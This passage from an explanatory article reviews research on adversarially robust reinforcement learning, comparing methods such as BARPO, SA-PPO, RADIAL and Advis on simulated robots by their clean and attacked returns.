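The agents learned to cross grids while avoiding holes or a cliff. After every 100 episodes, they moved to a new version of the grid with hazards in different places, and each agent went through 20 versions. Wu and Sims measured the drop in reward as the difference between the last 20 episodes on the old grid and the first 20 on the new one. They tried 51 values of β from 0 to 5, each with 50 random seeds.

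A larger penalty made the drop smaller but also lowered the reward that agents reached by the end of each grid. Some of this trade-off may come from using the drop as the measure, because an agent that has learned less about the old grid has less reward to lose when the grid changes. With the largest penalties, the reward sometimes rose after a change, which Wu and Sims attribute partly to slow learning, because the agents were still improving when the old grid ended. Comparing rewards immediately after each change would show whether the simpler policies did better on the new grid or had just done worse on the old one.

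How much reward an agent loses by using less information also depends on how it is trained. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) introduces an algorithm that trains policies to use few bits of information, partly by learning to predict what will happen next. At the same number of bits, its policies earned about five times as much reward as those trained with a standard method of limiting information, and they were more robust than policies from other approaches.

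Mutual information doesn't determine robustness to small attacks, however, because it measures how much an agent's actions depend on the state, not how easily an attacker can change what the agent observes. Suppose two agents choose between left and right, each using one bit of information about the state. The first reads a sensor that shows 0 or 1, and the second reads one that shows 0 or 0.01. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.05 can reverse the second agent's choice every time, but can't make the first sensor's two readings indistinguishable.

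One kind of complexity can increase while another decreases. Wu and Sims made SARSA more complicated to get simpler policies. The PPO agent for Highway had a neural network trained by an elaborate algorithm, but its policy probably used almost no information. A table of values has no network, but it can assign a different action to every state.

This suggests a further test of A2C and PPO: train agents with similar clean returns, then measure how much information their actions carry and how small a change to the observations alters those actions. If A2C agents keep more reward because they use less information, PPO agents trained with an information penalty should become similarly robust. If both use the same amount, the difference in robustness more likely comes from which features they rely on or how abruptly they respond to them.

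## Agents trained with and without an adversary

To measure how much robust training reduces an agent's performance, Li and colleagues compared PPO agents trained with and without an attacker on four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained 17 agents per method on each robot and reported the median one, so one lucky run can't explain the results.

The attacker could change every observed value by up to 0.05 on Walker2d, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on the other two robots. Li and colleagues tested each agent with six attacks. The weakest adds random noise, and the strongest two, SA-RL and PA-AD, train a separate reinforcement learning agent to reduce the tested agent's return as much as possible. The worst attacked return is an agent's lowest result across the six attacks.

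| Robot | Clean return, ordinary PPO | Clean return, trained against an attacker | Worst attacked return, ordinary PPO | Worst attacked return, trained against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Training against the attacker raised every robot's lowest return under attack, but it also reduced clean return by between 32% (Hopper) and 72% (HalfCheetah), so it is worthwhile only if attacks are common. If every attack is the worst of the six, the adversarially trained agent has a higher overall return only when attacks hit more than about 44% of episodes on Ant, 52% on Hopper and 73–74% on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Against weaker attacks, its return is often lower than the ordinary agent's. Under random noise, for example,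 the ordinary Walker2d agent had a return of 4,628, compared with 1,815 for the adversarially trained one.

The result was even worse on Humanoid, a robot with 348 observed values. Adversarial training reduced clean return from 5,227 to 551. Under the strongest of four attacks, the adversarially trained agent's return was 522, compared with 910 for the ordinary agent.

### How training gets stuck

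If attacks never change the best action, the same policy is best with and without an attack, but training may still fail to find it. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, so they can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists.

Ordinary training maximizes the clean return, which a policy earns when no one attacks it. Training against the strongest attacker maximizes the attacked return. The two returns are the same for a perfectly robust policy, but a fragile policy's attacked return is much lower than its clean return. Gradual changes that turn a poor robust policy into a good one may therefore pass through fragile policies with lower attacked returns than either.

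Li and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states and two actions. Here the states are called "low" and "high", and the actions "climb" and "drift":

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Climb | −0.45 | 30% |
| Low | Drift | −0.10 | 1% |
| High | Climb | 0.50 | 80% |
| High | Drift | 0.50 | 1% |

Each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Climbing is the best action in both states, because it makes the high state more likely and the high state gives more reward. The attacker can show the agent either state at any time. This can't hurt an agent that always climbs, so the best policy is also perfectly robust.

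Starting from an agent that always drifts, ordinary training can easily reach the best policy. The agent first learns to climb in the high state, where climbing carries no penalty, and then in the low state too. The table shows the returns at each stage, calculated from the rules above.

| Chance of climbing when shown low / high | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | −0.65 | −0.65 |
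| 0% / 50% | −0.45 | −1.45 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| 50% / 100% | 0.75 | −1.14 |
| 100% / 100% | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Clean return rises at every step, but attacked return falls sharply before it recovers. In the middle row, the agent climbs only when it sees the high state. If an attacker swaps the two observations, the agent incurs the penalty for climbing in the low state and drifts out of the high state. This gives the lowest return of any policy in this task.

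Learning to climb in both states at once also lowers the return at first. An agent that climbs 10% of the time in both states has a return of −0.78 with or without an attack, and as it climbs more often, the return falls to about −0.94 before it starts to rise. Every small step away from "always drift" therefore lowers the attacked return, so training against the strongest attacker stays at that policy. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies in this task ended at a poor policy.

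The perfectly robust policies in this task provably form two regions that touch at a single point, where the agent climbs about 78% of the time in both states. Training that moved only through robust policies would have to pass through this point to reach the best of them.

The example shows that training can get stuck, but it doesn't show that this happened to the robots. A network with thousands of parameters has many more directions in which to escape. The assumption of a shared best policy is also doubtful for robots. Their actions are continuous, so the best action probably changes slightly with almost every change of state. The attacks in the experiment could also use any observation within the budget.

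Even so, the robot results suggest that adversarial training failed to find better policies that existed. On all four robots, other methods in the same study produced agents with both a higher clean return and a higher return under the worst attack, so the adversarially trained agents did not need to give up clean return to be as robust as they were. On Hopper, one attack even raised the adversarially trained agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156, so false observations happened to lead it to better actions than true ones did.

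Another possible cause is that the attacker used in training only approximated the strongest one. For each step the agent had taken, the training attacker searched for the observation that would most reduce PPO's objective at that step, without planning for later steps.

### A milder attacker

Li and colleagues propose BARPO, which trains the agent against an attacker that searches for the observation causing the largest change in the agent's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, whether or not the change lowers the return. The agent still learns to maximize its return from the observations it is shown.

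This attacker can't do more damage than one that minimises the return, so the valleys are never deeper and often shallower. In the two-state task, it shows the agent the wrong state whenever the agent treats the two states differently. An agent that starts from "always drift" can learn to climb when it is shown the low state, because it is really in the high one. It then learns to climb when shown the high state as well. Its return against this attacker rises from −0.65 to 1.03 without falling along the way, and it ends at the best policy.

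The milder attacker is still useful for training because large changes in action probabilities are often harmful. Li and colleagues prove that when an attacker follows the gradient to lower the return, the return falls at least in proportion to the change in action probabilities, if the change is small and some other conditions hold. Some changes don't lower the return, though, because they lead to equally good or better actions.

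On the robots, replacing the strongest attacker with the milder one raised clean return by between 75% and 156%. It also raised the worst attacked return, by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% on the others. The full method adds the ordinary PPO objective to this training, with a weight κ on the robust part:

total loss = ordinary PPO loss + κ · loss under the milder attacker

With κ = 0 this is ordinary PPO. Each cell gives the clean return, then the worst attacked return:

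| Weight κ | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PPO) | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| 0.1 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

As with classifiers trained with TRADES, the first gains in robustness reduce clean performance less than later ones do. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 2,432 points of worst attacked return and lowers clean return by 296. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 adds only 255 points and lowers clean return by 994. But with κ = 0.1, the agents did at least as well as ordinary PPO on both measures, so they gained some robustness without losing any clean return. Their 85-point gain in clean return on HalfCheetah is too small to mean much, since the ordinary agent's return varied by far more than that between episodes.

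Adding the ordinary objective also helps when training against the strongest attacker. On HalfCheetah, it raised clean return from 1,412 to 4,997 and hardly changed the worst attacked return. Most of the 72% loss therefore came from training only on attacked observations. BARPO's main advantage over this combination is robustness, as its worst attacked return on HalfCheetah was almost three times as high. According to Li and colleagues, BARPO takes about twice as long to train as ordinary PPO.

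### Robust agents that match ordinary PPO

Several older methods also keep the ordinary objective and add something to it. They differ in what they add:

- SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper on attacked observations, adds a penalty for the largest change in action probabilities that an attacker can cause. It uses the same measure of change as BARPO's attacker, but penalises the change itself rather than its effect on reward.
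- RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, calculates bounds on the network's output instead of searching for an attack. Suppose that permitted changes could move the probability of an action anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. If the action turned out better than expected, training tries to raise the 0.3. If it turned out worse, training tries to lower the 0.6.
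- WocaR-PPO, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst attack, and favours actions for which this estimate is high.

Li and colleagues trained agents with all three and tested them with the same six attacks. Each cell again gives the clean return, then the worst attacked return:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
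|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

SA-PPO had a higher clean return than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, almost the same return on Ant, and a 5% lower return on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, SA-PPO's clean return was 6,315 and BARPO's was 6,615, compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO. These results are evidence against the idea that robust training must lower an agent's clean return. The loss depends heavily on the method. On Walker2d, RADIAL's clean return was 46% lower than ordinary PPO's, and its worst return under attack was only 90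 points higher.

Robust training might help even without an attack because it discourages an agent from reacting abruptly to small changes in its readings. The ordinary Hopper agent's return had a standard deviation of 638 across episodes, compared with 272 for SA-PPO and 20 for BARPO, which is consistent with the ordinary agent sometimes falling over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that a similar penalty improved both the clean return and the robustness of agents trained with TRPO and DDPG.

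However, PPO could probably have produced better ordinary agents. They trained for only 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The robust methods also had an extra setting to tune, and Li and colleagues chose its value by looking at the results. With longer training or better tuning, ordinary PPO might achieve a higher clean return than the robust methods.

Training against physical disturbances can have the same benefit. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots with TRPO, alternating with the training of a second agent that learned to push them off balance. The robots coped better than ordinary TRPO agents with changes such as a different body mass, and on some tasks, including HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they also earned more reward when nothing disturbed them. This may be because the pushes put the robot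 in awkward positions that it would rarely meet otherwise, giving it more practice at recovering.

But this is a different kind of robustness, because a robot that gets pushed still has accurate readings and can respond to its new position. Li and colleagues point out that reacting smoothly to observations doesn't guarantee protection against changes in the environment, because the agent chooses its action before the disturbance arrives.

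### Estimating attacked returns from ordinary experience

Training a second agent as the attacker takes extra experience, and WocaR-PPO needs an extra network. SA-PPO and RADIAL need neither, but they treat each step separately, so they don't account for how small mistakes add up over an episode. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) presents Advis, a method meant to avoid all three problems.

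Advis reuses episodes that the agent has already played without an attack. It uses bounds like RADIAL's to estimate how likely each action would have been under the worst attack, and then gives the episode a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (probability under the worst attack / actual probability)

Suppose an agent earned 100 points in a three-step episode. It took each action with a probability of 0.5, and an attacker could have reduced each probability to 0.4. The ratio at each step is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and multiplying the three ratios gives the episode a weight of about 0.51. The episode therefore contributes about 51 points to the estimated return under attack. The agent is then trained to raise this estimate or to reduce the gap between it and the return without an attack. Because the ratios are multiplied, the estimate includes harm that builds up over several steps.

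The multiplication also makes the weights of long episodes extremely small. With 1,000 steps instead of three, the weight would be about 10⁻⁹⁷, so the episode would have almost no influence. Andam and colleagues therefore calculate weights over short stretches of play, rescale them to add up to 1, and gradually raise the perturbation budget during training. The probabilities are approximate because the method finds the worst case for each action separately, and a single false observation may not produce all of these worst cases.

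Advis was compared with five other robust methods. Two of these, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, alternate between training the agent and training an attacker. SA-Reg is the penalty used in SA-PPO.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
| SA-ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 |
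| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| WocaR | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return under attack on all three robots, but the lowest clean return on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, WocaR had the highest clean return and the lowest return under attack. Across these robust methods, clean return and robustness seem to trade off, although RADIAL did poorly on both measures on Walker2d. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary PPO agent, so it can't show how much Advis lowers clean return.

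Some of the same methods performed very differently in the two studies. On HalfCheetah, WocaR's worst attacked return was 2,270 in Li and colleagues' tests and −89 in Andam and colleagues', while SA-PPO's was 1,443 in the first and 3,796 in the second. The perturbation budget was the same, but Andam and colleagues rewrote the training code and used a newer version of the simulator. They also tested each method by itself, whereas Li and colleagues' version of WocaR included a penalty like SA-PPO's. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original SA-PPO code that weakened one of its ways of searching for the worst observation, and newer methods had inherited the mistake.

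The tests differed too. An attacker that learns has its own settings, such as its learning rate, and Andam and colleagues found that the settings that worked best against one agent often worked poorly against another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, while they say earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They didn't test BARPO, so its returns under attack might also fall if the search for attackers were this thorough.

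These experiments also allow a comparison of PPO with A3C when both use the same defences. The attack here, RS, first learns how valuable each action is and then steers the agent towards bad ones. Each cell gives the lowest attacked return with PPO, then with A3C:

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 1,363 / 992 | 803 / 714 | 3,796 / 3,638 |
| RADIAL | 859 / 955 | 543 / 1,726 | 4,028 / 4,045 |
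| Advis | 1,613 / 996 | 3,190 / 2,170 | 4,119 / 4,164 |

PPO did better in five of the nine pairs and A3C in four, so the simpler algorithm had no consistent advantage. The choice of defence often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With PPO on Walker2d, switching from RADIAL to Advis raised the return under attack almost sixfold. Andam and colleagues don't report clean returns for the A3C agents, so relative robustness remains unknown.

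### Choosing between policies after deployment

A developer who must commit to one policy has to guess how often attacks will happen. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this guess by preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them during use, based on the reward each has earned so far.

Two HalfCheetah agents from Li and colleagues' experiments illustrate the possible gain from this. One is the ordinary agent, and the other is a robust agent trained only against BARPO's milder attacker, without the ordinary objective. Suppose a system plays 100 episodes and uses ten of them to try the agent that turns out to be worse.

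| | Average if no attack comes | Average under constant worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ordinary agent | 5,048 | −213 |
| Always the robust agent | 3,619 | 3,337 |
| Switch according to reward | 4,905 | 2,982 |

Switching between policies gives up a little performance in each situation but avoids large losses. Choosing which policies to prepare is difficult. Liu, Deng and colleagues show that adapting efficiently is hard when the system can choose from every possible policy, so they look for a small set during training. They keep a policy only if it does better than the others in the set against at least one attacker, and then search for another that adds something new. In tests on simulated robots, the method achieved higher returns than earlier defences, both with and without an attack.

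This recovers much of the performance that an agent loses by preparing for an attack that never comes, but it doesn't produce a single policy that is best both with and without an attack. It also needs many episodes and a reliable record of reward. The first attack could destroy a robot before it can adapt, and some systems receive no reward signal once they are in use.

### Losses that clean return doesn't show

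A robustly trained agent can match an ordinary one on clean return and still be worse in other ways. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested deep Q-learning agents on Atari games with natural changes to the picture, such as blur, small rotations and shifts, and different brightness and contrast. These changes can be made without access to the agent's network. Agents trained against adversarial attacks were more sensitive to them than ordinary agents.

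This is consistent with their resistance to attack, because the defences limit how much the agent reacts when each pixel changes by a tiny amount, whereas shifting the whole picture by a few pixels changes some values by most of their range. Robust training doesn't limit the agent's reaction to such a shift and may make it worse. The result doesn't hold for all robust training, since adversarially trained classifiers for medical images usually handled blur and noise better than ordinary ones did.

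Two studies of robot controllers found a different kind of problem, but both trained the controllers on examples with known correct answers, as is done with classifiers, rather than by reinforcement learning. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training Is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) that adversarial training changes when and how a controller makes mistakes. Some errors are brief, some persist, and some occur only under particular conditions.

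An average score can hide these differences. Suppose two controllers each steer a robot wrongly 1% of the time. One makes brief, scattered mistakes that the robot can correct a moment later. The other makes all its mistakes in sharp left-hand bends, so the robot may leave the road at the first such bend.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, testing newer training methods on driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods reduced the loss of accuracy somewhat, but the harm from that loss was still about ten times as large as the benefit from added robustness. SA-PPO and BARPO agents may not have this problem, since their clean returns are measured over whole episodes, where a badly timed mistake already lowers the score. But those episodes run in the simulator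 used for training, so they don't show how the agents would cope with a worn joint or a slippery floor.
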